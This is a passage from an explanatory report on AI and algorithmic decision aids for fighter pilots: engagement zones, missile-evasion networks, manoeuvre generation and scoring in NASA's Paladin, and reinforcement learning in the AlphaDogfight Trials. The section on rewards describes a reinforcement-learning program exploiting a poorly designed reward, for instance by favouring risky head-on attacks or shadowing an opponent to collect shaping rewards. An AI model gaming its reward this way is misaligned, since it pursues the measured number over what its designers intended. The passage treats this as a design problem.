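Individual errors can also be much larger than the average error. *Probabilistic Weapon Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (Stagg, Peterson and Weintraub, 2025) measured this for a simpler problem, planning a drone's route past a threat. The pursuer in the paper flies at constant speed on a flat map, makes one turn at its tightest radius and then goes straight. The program works out where the drone will be when the pursuer has used up its range. If the pursuer's shortest path to that point is no longer than its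 range, the drone is inside the engagement zone.

Stagg and colleagues then allow for uncertainty about the pursuer. They describe its position, heading, speed, range and turning radius by averages and spreads, draw many random combinations, and count how often the drone falls inside the zone. If it does in 300 of 1,000 draws, the estimated probability is 30%. This takes many calculations, so they compare three quicker approximations against it in 500,000 test cases.

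| Approximation | Average error in the probability | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line (linear) formula | 6.6 percentage points | 92 points |
| Curved (quadratic) formula | 5.7 points | 85 points |
| Neural network | 0.1 points | 4.5 points |

An error of 92 points can make near-certain danger look safe, or the reverse. The linear formula fails in predictable places, such as where the pursuer's shortest path switches from a left turn to a right turn, so a designer could test them separately. The neural network was much more accurate, but its test cases covered the same range of conditions as its training data.

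All of these errors come from comparing one calculation with another, not with a real missile. In the 60 km example, the neural network's average error would shift the outer limit by about two seconds, while a missile with 20% more reach than assumed would shift it by 20 seconds. A better approximation can't make up for poor intelligence about the missile, but the software can at least show that uncertainty by displaying a probability instead of a sharp line, which hides it.

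### Rattlesnaq

Rattlesnaq, an aid developed by the Swedish company Avioniq, shows a pilot where enemy missiles can reach. ADS's *BAE Systems trialling Avioniq's decision aid tech on Typhoon* (2025), a notice from the British aerospace trade body, calls its output a "dynamic, cumulative threat boundary". Rattlesnaq combines the reach of the known threats into one boundary and updates it continuously, so the pilot can see where the aircraft can fly without coming within range. In Jennings's *BAE Systems, Avioniq trial Rattlesnaq AI on Eurofighter Typhoon* (2025), Paul Smith, a former Typhoon pilot who leads BAE Systems' strategy for the aircraft, says that pilots used to do these calculations in their heads with rules of thumb, while flying at high g and managing their weapons.

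Avioniq calls its method "verifiable AI". Mikael Grev, the company's founder and a former combat pilot, explains the term in a column (*Opportunities with AI in military technology*). He argues that "winning the engagement" is too poorly defined for anyone to check a program's answer. The pilot may also have information or priorities that the program lacks, and events in the air move too fast for a pilot to check its output by hand. Avioniq therefore trains small programs to answer narrow questions. His example is how many g an aircraft must pull to evade an incoming AA-10C, a Soviet-designed missile. The answer is a number between zero and nine, and engineers can simulate the same situation to check the program's answer.

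A number like this gives the pilot more information than a warning that a missile is in range. At 3 g the pilot can probably wait, but at 8 g there is hardly any margin left. The no-escape zone begins where the number exceeds what the aircraft and pilot can manage.

Grev writes that developing each program takes billions of simulations and that engineers can check the results for all combinations of inputs. Height, speed and angle vary continuously, so "all combinations" has to mean a fine grid or a very large sample. Eight inputs with 20 values each make 25.6 billion combinations. A check on that scale could give strong evidence that the program matches the simulator, but it provides no evidence that the simulator matches the missile. Grev says the method requires a model of the missile. If that model underestimates the missile's reach by 20%, the program can pass every check and still misplace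 the boundary.

Published accounts disagree about what the pilot sees. Grev says Avioniq deliberately avoids giving a heading or flight path. FW MAG's *BAE Systems and Avioniq AB together to bring artificial intelligence on Typhoon* reports that Rattlesnaq suggests a flight path that keeps the fighter out of reach. The reporter may have mistaken a boundary with a gap in it for a suggested route, or the Typhoon version may do more than Grev's column describes. The difference matters because a boundary is a status display, which leaves the pilot to choose a course, while a suggested path is a command display, which gives the pilot a course to follow.

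The trials with BAE Systems took place in a Typhoon simulator at Warton in Lancashire. Jennings reports that all testing up to June 2025 was in a synthetic environment and that the companies were mainly targeting a future Typhoon cockpit with a large display. The companies say that the aid improves survivability and lets one aircraft defeat more threats. ADS mentions several technical demonstrations but gives no measurements to support those claims, such as how often pilots strayed into range with and without the boundary.

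Osborne reports in *Avioniq Pilot Aid Maps Missile Threats To Boost Fighter Survivability* that Rattlesnaq is also embedded in another aircraft, an undisclosed Western combat aircraft. If so, the software has run outside a laboratory. While the aircraft remains secret, outsiders cannot find out how many pilots use the aid or whether it has helped them.

### Several missiles at once

The software has to test each manoeuvre against all the missiles together, because a map of their separate zones does not show whether the pilot can escape them all. Suppose one opponent is 30 km ahead and another is 30 km behind, both with the invented missile. The pilot is outside the 25 km no-escape limit of each. But turning away from the first means flying towards the second, whose missile reaches 60 km against an approaching target, so neither direction is safe if both fire.

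*Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (2024) describes one way to do this. Scukins, Klein and colleagues, most of whom work for the Swedish aircraft manufacturer Saab, designed the program for remote drone operators. They note that operators tend to concentrate on the most serious threat and lose track of the others. A missile can take up to several minutes to arrive, and the aircraft that launched it may guide it without the missile giving off any signal of its own. The program therefore works from an estimate of where and when each missile was launched.

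The program considers eight descending escape manoeuvres, one for each main compass direction. For each manoeuvre, Scukins and colleagues simulated 50,000 encounters between an unmanned F-16 and a single missile, then trained a neural network to predict the miss distance, the closest the missile comes to the aircraft. When several missiles are in the air, the program predicts a miss distance for each one and keeps the smallest. The invented figures below show the calculation for two missiles and three of the directions.

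| Escape direction | Miss distance, missile 1 | Miss distance, missile 2 | Figure the program keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3.0 km | 0.1 km | 0.1 km |
| East | 1.2 km | 0.9 km | 0.9 km |
| South | 0 km | 2.5 km | 0 km |

The safest direction is east, even though it is not the best choice against either missile alone. The operator sees all the directions, coloured from green to red around an aircraft symbol, and may accept some risk to continue the mission. If every direction is red, the operator knows that running away will not work and can try something the model leaves out, such as jamming or decoys.

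Scukins and colleagues trained the networks on exact launch positions, but in combat the program would have only estimates. They also assume good knowledge of the enemy's missiles, and acknowledge that the predicted miss distances will be too optimistic if those missiles are better than expected. The method could in principle be used in a piloted fighter, but the pilot would have to both read the predictions and fly the turns.

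### Whether to engage

Deciding whether to start a fight takes more than knowing where missiles can reach. The program that Dantas and colleagues built for this decision, introduced earlier, is a useful early example because they published nearly every step. They ran their two-against-two patrol scenario 3,729 times, for 12 minutes each, varying the starting positions, the heights, the distances at which pilots would commit or fire, and the risk pilots would accept. The simulations produced 10,316 engagements, each lasting from when a simulated pilot committed until that pilot first turned away or broke from a missile.

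They then needed a number for how well each engagement had gone. With advice from experienced specialists, they defined an index for defending a patrol point:

index = 0.2 × share of missiles left + 0.4 × own position score + 0.4 × enemy position score

The own position score falls along an S-shaped curve from 0.99 when the pilot is 8 km from the patrol point to 0.01 at 12 km. The enemy score rises from 0.01 when an opponent is 8 km from the point to 0.99 at 12 km, and the program averages it over the opponents. A pilot who has three of four missiles left and is 10 km from the point, with both opponents 12 km from it, scores 0.15 for missiles, 0.20 for own position and 0.40 for enemy position, or about 0.75 in total. If both opponents move in to 10 km, the total drops to 0.55. Firing one of the four missiles lowers it by 0.05.

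The program receives 17 inputs. Five describe the geometry: the distance, the angle from which the pilot approaches the target, and the differences in heading, height and speed. Four are the outer and no-escape limits of each side's missiles, so any error in the engagement zones carries over into this advice. The other eight cover the pilot's risk tolerance before and after firing, the planned firing point, whether the aircraft has a working radar warning receiver, how well placed the pilot is to attack, how exposed the pilot is, and each side's policy on when to shoot. In a real fight, the pilot would have to guess the enemy's policy.

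From these facts, a method called XGBoost almost instantly predicts the average index over the engagement. It builds a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.054. The index averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so guessing 0.53 every time would have given a typical error of 0.12. XGBoost's error is a little under half of that, which means it explains about 80% of the variance.

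That is a good result for predicting this index in this simulator, but it may somewhat overstate the program's performance. Each simulation supplied nearly three engagements on average, and two opponents in one fight face much the same situation from opposite sides. Dantas and colleagues say they set aside 20% of the data for testing, but not whether they kept engagements from the same fight together. If they did not, some test cases closely resembled cases the program had already seen.

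The index is harder to defend as advice. A score of 0.75 does not mean that three out of four such engagements succeed, although Dantas and colleagues describe the index as a probability of success. The formula has no term for losing an aircraft or shooting one down. A pilot whose priority is survival would want a different formula, and the program would have to learn it from scratch. The prediction also covers only what happens if the pilot commits now, so the pilot cannot compare that choice with waiting 20 seconds or declining the fight. It is based on how well simulated pilots did by following fixed rules, which a human pilot may not follow.

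### When to fire

After studying the decision to engage, the group studied the decision to shoot. A pilot who sees only the outer limit and the no-escape limit learns little about the large space between them. For a target in that space, PoKER estimates the probability that a missile fired now would destroy it. Dantas and colleagues simulated the 10 million launches mentioned above, recorded how closely each missile passed its target, and used a warhead model to convert that distance into a probability of destruction. They then trained three kinds of program to predict the probability from the launch conditions. The best, a neural network, was off by 2.3 percentage points on average. Its root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 7.2 points, so some of its predictions were much further out.

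The shooter cannot know how far the target will turn or how soon, so PoKER assumes that it will turn directly away, give or take about 5%, after a delay of 15 to 30 seconds that depends on which way it was facing. Specialists chose these values, and a separate group of experts judged them plausible. Dantas and colleagues call their estimate conservative because the target always makes the most defensive turn, but the delay makes it less conservative. A target approaching at 300 metres per second flies 4.5 km closer in 15 seconds, so a pilot who reacts at once will be harder to hit than the program estimates. They also left the load factor out of the inputs because it was strongly correlated with the size of the turn, so the program cannot distinguish a gentle turn from a hard one through the same angle.

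These assumptions affect the two sides differently. A pilot who relies on too high a probability when deciding to shoot wastes a missile. If the software applied the same calculation to an enemy's shot, it would overstate the danger by treating its own pilot as slow to react. Dantas and colleagues propose simulations with human pilots and data from training launches as the next step. These would replace the assumed delay with a measured one.

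## How does it generate and rank manoeuvres?

Once a pilot has committed to a fight, an aid can recommend what to fly next. In one well-documented method, the software generates several candidate manoeuvres about once a second, predicts where each would leave the two aircraft, scores the predicted situations and chooses the highest-scoring manoeuvre. NASA's research on dogfighting produced two programs that work this way, the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (1975) and Paladin (1993), which grew out of the earlier program. Both flew simulated aircraft themselves, so their results concern choosing a manoeuvre rather than advising a pilot.

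### The Adaptive Maneuvering Logic

In the early 1970s, NASA had a simulator in which two pilots could fight each other, each in a dome with a projected image of the other's aircraft. Human opponents vary, which makes it hard to compare aircraft designs, so NASA commissioned a computer opponent that would always fight the same way. Burgin, Fogel and Phelps (1975), in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program*, first considered programming the classic manoeuvres from pilots' training manuals. One of these is the high-speed yo-yo, a climb and dive that keeps an attacker from flying past a turning opponent. They gave up the idea partly because the manuals were too vague. One manual's instruction was to use the yo-yo "when it becomes apparent" that staying inside the opponent's turn will be impossible. Pilots also reported that they rarely finish a classic manoeuvre, because the situation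 keeps changing.

Their program instead builds a fight from short pieces, each with its own bank angle, load factor and thrust. It chooses a new piece every half second to two seconds. An aircraft that is already turning has four standard candidates: continue the same turn, tilt it slightly to one side while pulling as hard as possible, do the same to the other side, or fly straight. The program adds others, such as the hardest possible turn towards the opponent, when the situation calls for them.

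The program predicts the opponent's path by fitting a curve to its last three recorded positions, typically one second apart. If an aircraft moved 200 metres north in one second and 180 metres in the next, the curve continues the trend, and the program predicts 160 metres in the third second and 140 in the fourth. It usually predicts two to four seconds ahead. For its own aircraft, it assumes that each candidate manoeuvre follows part of a circle at constant speed.

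The program then scores each predicted situation with 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent is in front, whether either aircraft can see or fire at the other, and how the two compare in energy. Each question has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the questions answered "yes". Users can change the weights. Once the missiles are gone, they can set the weights of the missile questions to zero, and the program will try for a gun shot instead. A predicted height below 300 feet subtracts 13 points, which cancels most of a perfect score.

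Burgin and colleagues usually gave all 15 questions a weight of one, but several questions overlap. An opponent straight ahead, in range and flying away earns one point for being in front, another for being within reach of the weapons, another for lying inside a cone ahead of the nose, and another for being less than 60 degrees off the nose. Equal weights therefore favour pointing at the opponent, which counts several times, over energy, which has only one question.

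Yes-or-no answers also make the score jump. If the limit is 60 degrees, an opponent at 59 degrees adds a point and one at 61 degrees adds nothing. Burgin and Sidor (1988), in *Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation*, report that a later version replaced some of these answers with continuous scores, which separated similar candidates better.

A continuous score can still hide an important difference. Burgin and Sidor describe an index that combines two angles: λ, between the aircraft's direction of flight and the direction to the opponent, and ε, between the opponent's course and a course directly away from the aircraft.

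index = 50 × (1 − λ/180) + 50 × (1 − ε/180)

An aircraft directly behind an opponent that is flying straight away scores 100. Two fighters flying side by side in the same direction score 50 each, because both angles are 90 degrees. Two fighters passing in opposite directions also score 50 each, although they will be far apart within seconds. Burgin and Sidor suggest adding the rate at which the direction to the opponent changes, which is zero for the pair flying together and high for the pair passing.

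In December 1973, an earlier version with 12 simpler questions fought two experienced people in the simulator. Against a Navy pilot who had flown about 150 missions over Vietnam, it won nine fights, lost four and drew two. Against a NASA engineer who knew the simulator very well, it won ten, lost three and drew one. In the Navy pilot's fights, the winner was the side that held an attacking position for longer.

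Burgin and colleagues acknowledge that the program had an unrealistic advantage. Its aircraft could roll quickly while pulling high g and stayed perfectly controllable at very low speed. A human who tried the same roll in the simulated F-4 was likely to spin, and the Navy pilot's five shortest fights all ended in spins. A pilot following the program's advice would have had to fly its chosen manoeuvres in an aircraft that could spin.

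### Paladin's decision cycle

*Trial Maneuver Generation and Selection in the Paladin Tactical Decision Generation System* (Chappell, McManus and Goodrich, 1993) describes the successor, which NASA used to study whether very agile aircraft would have a tactical advantage. Paladin receives only the opponent's position. It fits the same kind of curve to the last three positions to estimate the opponent's speed and load factor, and fills in everything else by assuming that the opponent's aircraft performs like its own. This assumption is fair between two identical simulated aircraft, but it could make an aid's estimates wrong against an unfamiliar type.

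Paladin then sorts the situation into one of six modes, based on its mission, the state of its systems and the positions of the two aircraft. Each mode has its own scoring weights and interval between decisions. Paladin decides once a second in a neutral situation, every half second when disengaging, every quarter of a second when evading, and every eighth of a second when avoiding the ground. It always predicts four intervals ahead, which is four seconds in a neutral situation but only one second when evading.

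The situation also determines which of five schemes Paladin uses to generate candidates. "Fast" and "slow" in the table mean above or below the speed at which the aircraft turns best.

| Scheme | When Paladin uses it | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Fine tracking | It can shoot, or nearly can | 28 |
| Over-the-top reversal | It is fast, and the opponent is heading almost the opposite way or following close behind | One steep pull-up |
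| High-speed turning | It is fast and has a long way to turn | Ten climbing turns |
| Low-speed turning | It is slow and has a long way to turn | Ten diving turns |
| Target acquisition | All other situations, which make up most of a fight | A selection from 42 |

The 28 fine-tracking candidates combine seven bank angles with four load levels. One bank angle points the turn straight at the opponent, and the other six lie up to 7.5 degrees to either side. The load levels are 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the most the aircraft can pull at that moment. Most are gentle because the nose already points almost at the target, but the full load is included because a nearby target can suddenly require a hard turn.

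The two turning schemes use height to manage speed. An aircraft flying faster than its best turning speed climbs during the turn, which slows it sooner than a level turn would and stores the surplus speed as height. An aircraft flying too slowly dives to regain speed. For target acquisition, Paladin tries wider bank angles and six load levels, starting with the hardest turns and skipping any bank the aircraft cannot reach or hold.

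Paladin uses a separate set of rules to suggest one throttle setting for the situation, rather than generating candidates. The setting might hold the best turning speed, for example, or slow the aircraft so that a pursuer flies past. Trying three throttle settings with every fine-tracking candidate would raise the number of predictions from 28 to 84.

Paladin scores each candidate manoeuvre on 17 questions about the predicted positions. Each answer falls on a continuous scale from −1 (bad) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (good). Paladin multiplies each answer by its weight for the current mode and adds the results. Chappell and colleagues adjusted the weights using simulated fights from 32 starting positions, then checked them against 320. They write that no single measure fully captures how well an aircraft has fought, so the tuning involved judgement about what counts as a good fight.

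### How prediction errors change the choice

Paladin's predictions are often wrong because the opponent can change course and because the full model of Paladin's own aircraft takes too long to run for every candidate manoeuvre. To measure the effect, Chappell and colleagues compared Paladin's choices with those it would have made with perfect information, across 10,773 decisions in 32 simulated fights against an equivalent opponent. Paladin used the wrong generating scheme in 0.04% of decisions, or about four. In 6.8% of decisions, about 735, it chose the wrong manoeuvre because it had mispredicted the opponent.

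Chappell and colleagues conclude that Paladin is relatively insensitive to such errors, but the 6.8% covers only errors about the opponent. Those errors typically changed the scores by 0.77 points (root mean square). Including errors about Paladin's own path raised the figure to 1.96, compared with 11.4 for the scores themselves. Most of the error therefore came from Paladin's simplified prediction of its own aircraft's path. One simplification is that it assumes constant speed, whereas the textbook aircraft introduced earlier would lose about 11 knots in four seconds if it held its tightest turn while staying level.

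A two-point error in scoring does not always change the ranking. If Paladin gets the opponent's position wrong, the scores of all the candidate manoeuvres may rise or fall together, and the best one can still rank first.

The test also gave Paladin exact positions. Chappell and colleagues cite earlier work in which realistic noise made little difference, but an aid in a real fighter would depend on tracks that can lag, split or swap. They add that tuning tends to give unreliable information a low weight, so Paladin may be more sensitive to new errors in information that used to be reliable. Engineers would have to retune Paladin if they added a new sensor.

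Burgin and colleagues report that when their program lost, it had sometimes generated a good manoeuvre and misjudged it, and at other times had never generated the best one. Paladin's error test detects only misjudgements, because it compares the chosen manoeuvre with others on the list. Generating more candidates would make omissions less likely, but each one uses computing time that could go into more accurate predictions.

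### The same manoeuvres under different weights

This example uses three invented manoeuvres to show how much a ranking depends on the weights. Each manoeuvre has a score from 0 to 1 for pointing (how well it brings the nose towards the opponent), energy (how much speed and height it leaves) and safety (how well it keeps clear of the opponent's weapons). For attack, the weights are 0.6 for pointing and 0.2 each for energy and safety. For evasion, they are 0.6 for safety and 0.2 each for pointing and energy.

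| Candidate | Pointing | Energy | Safety | Attack score | Evasion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level turn | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Climbing turn | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Diving escape | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The attack score for the level turn, for example, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. For the same aircraft and predictions, the evasion weights reverse the ranking. A program that misclassifies an evasive situation as an attacking one would therefore rank the worst option first.

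A program with only the two modes in the table would never recommend the climbing turn here, although that manoeuvre ranks first for more than half of the range of weights between them. Suppose the software gradually moves weight from pointing to safety and keeps energy at 0.2. The climbing turn overtakes the level turn when the weight on pointing falls to 0.47, and the diving escape takes the lead when that weight falls to 0.24.

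The diving escape's lead of 0.02 is too small to rely on. If its safety score were 0.86 instead of 0.90, the climbing turn would rank first. If the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.05, the manoeuvre with a lead of 0.02 is the wrong choice about a third of the time. The software could present these two manoeuvres as a tie.

A weighted sum also allows a very good score to make up for an unacceptable one. With the attack weights, a candidate with perfect pointing and energy but a safety score of zero would get 0.80 and rank above all three. Designers can prevent this with a large penalty, like the 13 points for flying too low, or by having the software rank only candidates that reach a minimum safety score.

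### Rules and fuzzy logic

Trying many candidate manoeuvres was too slow for the minicomputers of the 1980s. One simulator could not run the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic in real time even with 50 milliseconds for each step. Burgin and Sidor therefore replaced the trial manoeuvres with rules that link a situation directly to an action. A typical rule would slow the aircraft when an opponent approaches quickly from behind, so that the opponent flies past.

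A computer can apply rules quickly, and an engineer can trace each choice to the rule that produced it. But someone has to foresee the situations the rules must cover, and a rule for one aircraft may not suit another. In a version that Burgin and Sidor's company was developing, Navy pilots with recent experience in the F-14 and F-18 built the rules.

Rules with sharp limits, like yes-or-no questions, can make the advice jump when a measurement changes slightly. Fuzzy logic smooths these jumps by letting a statement be partly true. Suppose an opponent counts as fully "close" at 1 km, half close at 2 km and not close at all at 3 km. The rule for slowing down applies when the opponent is close and approaching fast. If "close" is 0.5 true and "approaching fast" is 0.8 true, a common method takes the smaller number and applies the rule at half strength. A small change in distance then causes only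 a small change in the advice. The designers still have to choose the 1 km and 3 km limits, so the result depends on their judgement as much as it would with a set of weights.

An opponent may also learn to anticipate rules. Burgin and Sidor used random numbers to introduce some standard fighter manoeuvres and make their program less predictable. This makes sense against a human opponent, but a pilot who gets different advice in two identical situations may reasonably wonder whether the aid is working.

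### Searching through the opponent's replies

The Adaptive Maneuvering Logic and Paladin predict that the opponent will continue its current manoeuvre. Game-theoretic search instead accounts for how the opponent might reply to each candidate manoeuvre.

Suppose a level turn scores 0.9 if the opponent keeps turning the same way but 0.2 if the opponent reverses, and a climbing turn scores 0.6 and 0.5 in the same two cases. The level turn ranks first if the software assumes the opponent won't reverse, but the climbing turn ranks first if it assumes the opponent will make the best possible reply, because the climbing turn's worst score is 0.5 and the level turn's is 0.2. If the software can estimate how likely a reversal is, it can instead rank the turns by their average scores, weighted by that likelihood. The level turn then ranks first as long as the chance of a reversal is below 50%.

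The worst-case method protects against a clever opponent but can be too cautious against one who is distracted or hasn't seen the aircraft. It also takes a lot of computing. If each side has ten options, there are 100 combinations after one exchange and 100 million after four. Burgin and colleagues ruled out game theory because it needed more calculations than a computer could then do in real time.

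A related approach, differential game theory, lets both sides adjust their controls continuously instead of taking turns. Burgin and Sidor write that it works best in idealised situations, such as two aircraft that stay at the same height. Computers have become far faster since they wrote, but each further exchange of moves still multiplies the number of combinations. A practical search therefore must stop after a few seconds of simulated flight and score the position reached, so the problem of writing a good scoring function remains.

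A score for a position a few seconds ahead has to account for everything that happens afterwards. Burgin and Sidor report that when engineers adapted the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic to dodge surface-to-air missiles, choosing what looked best in the short term did not keep the aircraft far enough from the missile. The program had to predict each escape up to the missile's closest approach. A dogfight has no such clear end and may go on for minutes.

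### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning estimates from experience how a fight is likely to continue. A program plays many simulated fights, tries different actions and receives rewards, which are numbers that designers attach to outcomes. From these it learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. With many methods, it also learns a value for each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from that point on.

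Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. If the program wins 70% of its fights from a position and loses 30%, the value of that position is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This learned value can replace the hand-written score in the generate, predict and score cycle. The program then ranks a turn that leads to this position above one that leads to a position with a value of 0.1, even if the second turn points the nose better.

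The program doesn't have to finish every fight to learn the values, because they are linked:

value now = reward until the next decision + discount × value of the next situation

The discount is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.99 and one decision per second, a reward a minute away counts for about 55% of its full amount. A lower discount makes the program favour tactics that bring quick results.

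A learned value predicts results against the opponents used in training, in the simulated aircraft, with the program itself flying, and it may be less reliable when any of these change. Because it is a single number, such as 0.4, the pilot can't see from it that a manoeuvre is good for energy but poor for pointing, as a hand-written score can show. Designers can provide that detail by training the program to estimate those parts separately.

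### Rewards that favour unacceptable tactics

A program learns to maximise the reward it receives, which may differ from what the designers intended. In an invented example, a head-on attack destroys the opponent 60% of the time and loses the aircraft the other 40%. A more patient approach wins 40% of the time, loses 5% and otherwise ends in a draw. If the designers give 1 for a win and 0 for any other result, the head-on attack earns 0.6 on average and the patient approach 0.4, so the program learns the head-on attack even though it loses the aircraft eight times as often.

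With a penalty of 1 for a loss, the averages become 0.2 and 0.35, so the program ranks the patient option higher. It does so whenever the penalty for a loss is more than about 0.57 times the reward for a win. Somebody has to decide how many wins a pilot's life is worth, because simulation can't determine it.

A program rewarded only at the end of a fight gets little information early in training about which actions helped, because it hardly ever wins. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way, such as 0.01 for every second spent behind the opponent. But if a win earns 1, a program that wins after 20 seconds behind the opponent earns 1.2 in total, while one that follows the opponent for five minutes without shooting earns 3. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that such rewards often encourage behaviour that nobody intended. They instead trained their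 own programs on easier tasks first and moved gradually towards the full fight.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DeMay and colleagues work at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the trials for DARPA. Eight teams entered programs that fought simulated one-on-one dogfights, and the finals took place in August 2020. The laboratory supplied practice opponents, ranging from an aircraft that flew straight and level to programs trained with reinforcement learning.

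The laboratory's most advanced programs trained by fighting earlier versions of themselves, a method called self-play. When a new version won often enough, the system added a copy to the pool of opponents. It chose stronger opponents more often but kept some variety, because a program that trains against one opponent may learn only how to beat that one. Even a varied pool can lack tactics that none of the earlier versions discovered.

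Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Its program then fought a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew with a virtual reality headset, and won all five fights. In the last one, the pilot survived the first few passes by manoeuvring hard up and down instead of staying in the same plane of motion.

The result showed that a program could beat an expert in close combat, at least in that simulator. But five fights against one pilot are a small sample, since a pilot with a 45% chance of winning each fight would still lose all five about 5% of the time. The program also received perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic, so the tracking errors described earlier could not affect it.

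They attribute much of Heron's success to aggressive, very accurate head-on gun attacks. Two fighters approaching each other at a combined 1,000 knots cover 3,000 feet, the gun range Burgin and Sidor use, in 1.8 seconds. A pilot who shoots head-on therefore has very little time to avoid a collision, and a pilot following an aid that recommended the attack would also have to aim as precisely as the program did. Whether a program learns to avoid such attacks depends on how the simulator treats collisions and how much the reward penalises them.

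The trials are now mainly of historical interest. Later programs, such as Centaur from the German company Helsing, have moved from simulators to real fighters.

### From choosing a manoeuvre to advising a pilot

Burgin and Sidor write that helping pilots was the long-term goal of the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic. In one early attempt, the aircraft maker Northrop used a version of it to generate escapes from surface-to-air missiles for a research programme called Pilot's Associate. It ran in a flight simulator and could either show the manoeuvre as cues on the pilot's head-up display or send it straight to the flight controls. The software avoided two missiles at once at very low altitude, but Burgin and Sidor do not say whether a pilot was following the cues, so it may have been controlling the simulated aircraft directly.

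A pilot cannot use a list of 28 fine-tracking manoeuvres, many of which differ by only 2.5 degrees of bank. To the pilot, the top three may be the same turn. The software could group similar candidates, such as hard turns, climbing turns and escapes, and show the best one from each group, or only the best overall. If two different kinds of manoeuvre score almost the same, showing both lets the pilot choose between them on other grounds.

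The advice also has to stay the same long enough for the pilot to act on it. The Adaptive Maneuvering Logic sometimes chose a manoeuvre that it soon had to reverse. Burgin and colleagues found that this often helped, because it confused the opposing pilot. On a cockpit display, such reversals would confuse the pilot the software is supposed to help. Burgin and Sidor report that an early version could reverse its command inappropriately over several decisions when the aircraft was pointing almost straight up in a loop, and the aircraft eventually stalled.

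Designers can steady the ranking by requiring a new candidate to lead by a set margin before it replaces the current advice. With the standard deviation of 0.05 from the earlier example, a candidate that leads by about 0.08 would actually be better roughly 95% of the time. If the climbing turn was already on the screen, the diving escape's lead of 0.02 would be too small to replace it. Another method is to wait until a candidate has led for three decisions in a row. At one decision per second, this adds two seconds, which is too long if a missile or the ground is close, so missile and ground warnings need to bypass the delay.

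The pilot adds a delay too. Paladin predicts only one second ahead when evading, so if a pilot took two seconds to notice the advice, understand it and begin the manoeuvre, the whole period it had scored would already be over. An aid has to predict where both aircraft will be when the pilot begins to respond, generate candidate manoeuvres from there, and score them over the time that follows.

Predictions of the opponent's movement become less reliable further ahead, because an unexpected manoeuvre, such as the 6 g turn in the earlier tracking example, causes an error that grows roughly with the square of the time. Burgin and colleagues found that predictions of five to ten seconds were acceptable when the aircraft were far apart, but that close combat needed shorter ones. A two-second delay therefore matters more in close combat than at long range.

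The best manoeuvre for a program to fly may not be the best one to recommend to a pilot, who may start it late or fly it less precisely. Suppose the level turn from the earlier example scores 0.70 if it starts immediately but 0.50 if it starts two seconds late, while the climbing turn scores 0.62 if immediate and 0.60 if late. The program should fly the level turn, but the aid should recommend the climbing turn. To find such cases, designers could score each candidate with several delays and with small errors in bank and load factor. Burgin and colleagues had already built something similar into the version of their program that did not run in real time. It could randomly vary quantities such as the decision time and the estimated distance to the opponent, in most cases by up to 20%, to imitate a human pilot's imperfect judgement.

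## Which manoeuvres are excluded as physically infeasible?

The feasibility filter removes manoeuvres that the aircraft cannot fly or that would make the pilot lose consciousness, either before or during ranking. Without it, impossible manoeuvres would often rank first. A 12 g turn, for example, would score highly because it would bring the nose round faster than any real turn, even though the aircraft could never reach the predicted position. Chappell and colleagues built filters into NASA's Paladin program partly for this reason. They write that predictions which are consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic bias the choice away from the best manoeuvre.

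### Physics, rules and what changes them

The limits fall into six kinds. In the table, "stores" means the weapons and fuel tanks an aircraft carries under its wings and body.

| Limit | Physics or rule | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Physics | Speed, height, weight of fuel and stores, wing damage |
| Structure | A rule, set below the load that would break the airframe | Stores, fuel, damage |
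| Roll rate | Physics, though flight controls may impose a lower cap | Speed, how hard the aircraft is pulling, stores, damage |
| Energy | Physics | Thrust, height, weight, drag from stores, engine damage |
| Ground clearance | Physics down to the ground, plus a rule for the buffer above it | Speed, dive angle, bank, terrain |
| Pilot's body | Physiology, which air forces turn into a rule | Training, fatigue, anti-g suit, how quickly the load builds up |

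Unlike a physical limit, a rule can be broken, and a pilot might have good reason to break one. Pulling 10 g in an aircraft with a 9 g limit may damage it, but less than a missile would. If the flight controls allow 10 g, software that excludes every manoeuvre above 9 g could remove the pilot's only escape. It could instead list such manoeuvres separately and show which rule each one breaks.

### The lift limit at different speeds

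An aircraft can pull only 1 g at its level stalling speed. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the most it can pull at any other speed is

maximum load factor = (speed / stalling speed)²

A hypothetical fighter stalls at 70 metres per second near sea level and has a structural limit of 9 g. At 200 metres per second, its wings can produce at most 8.2 g, so the filter removes a 9 g turn even though the structure would withstand it. The fighter can pull 9 g only at or above its corner speed, 210 metres per second. At 120 metres per second, its wings can produce at most 2.9 g. By the turn-rate formula above, the best level turn is about 23 degrees per second at 200 metres per second and about 13 at 120, so half a circle takes about eight seconds at the higher speed and 14 at the lower.

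These figures change during a flight as the fighter burns fuel and releases stores. If the fighter weighs 20% more, the same lift supports a smaller multiple of its weight, and the limit at 200 metres per second drops from 8.2 g to 6.8 g. Height has a larger effect. At about 22,000 feet the air is half as dense as at sea level, so at the same true airspeed the lighter fighter can pull only about 4.1 g. A filter that stored one maximum load factor would be wrong for most of the flight.

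Energy limits how long a manoeuvre can last. The fighter needs at least 198 metres per second to pull 8 g. If it starts an 8 g level turn at 200 metres per second and drag slows it by 5 metres per second every second, it drops below that speed in less than half a second. After four seconds it is flying at 180 metres per second and can pull only 6.6 g. A check at the start would pass the 8 g turn even though the fighter cannot hold it. Paladin would not detect this loss of speed, because it sets its load levels from the current maximum and assumes constant speed. A better filter would repeat the lift check at each step of the predicted path.

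### The pilot's body

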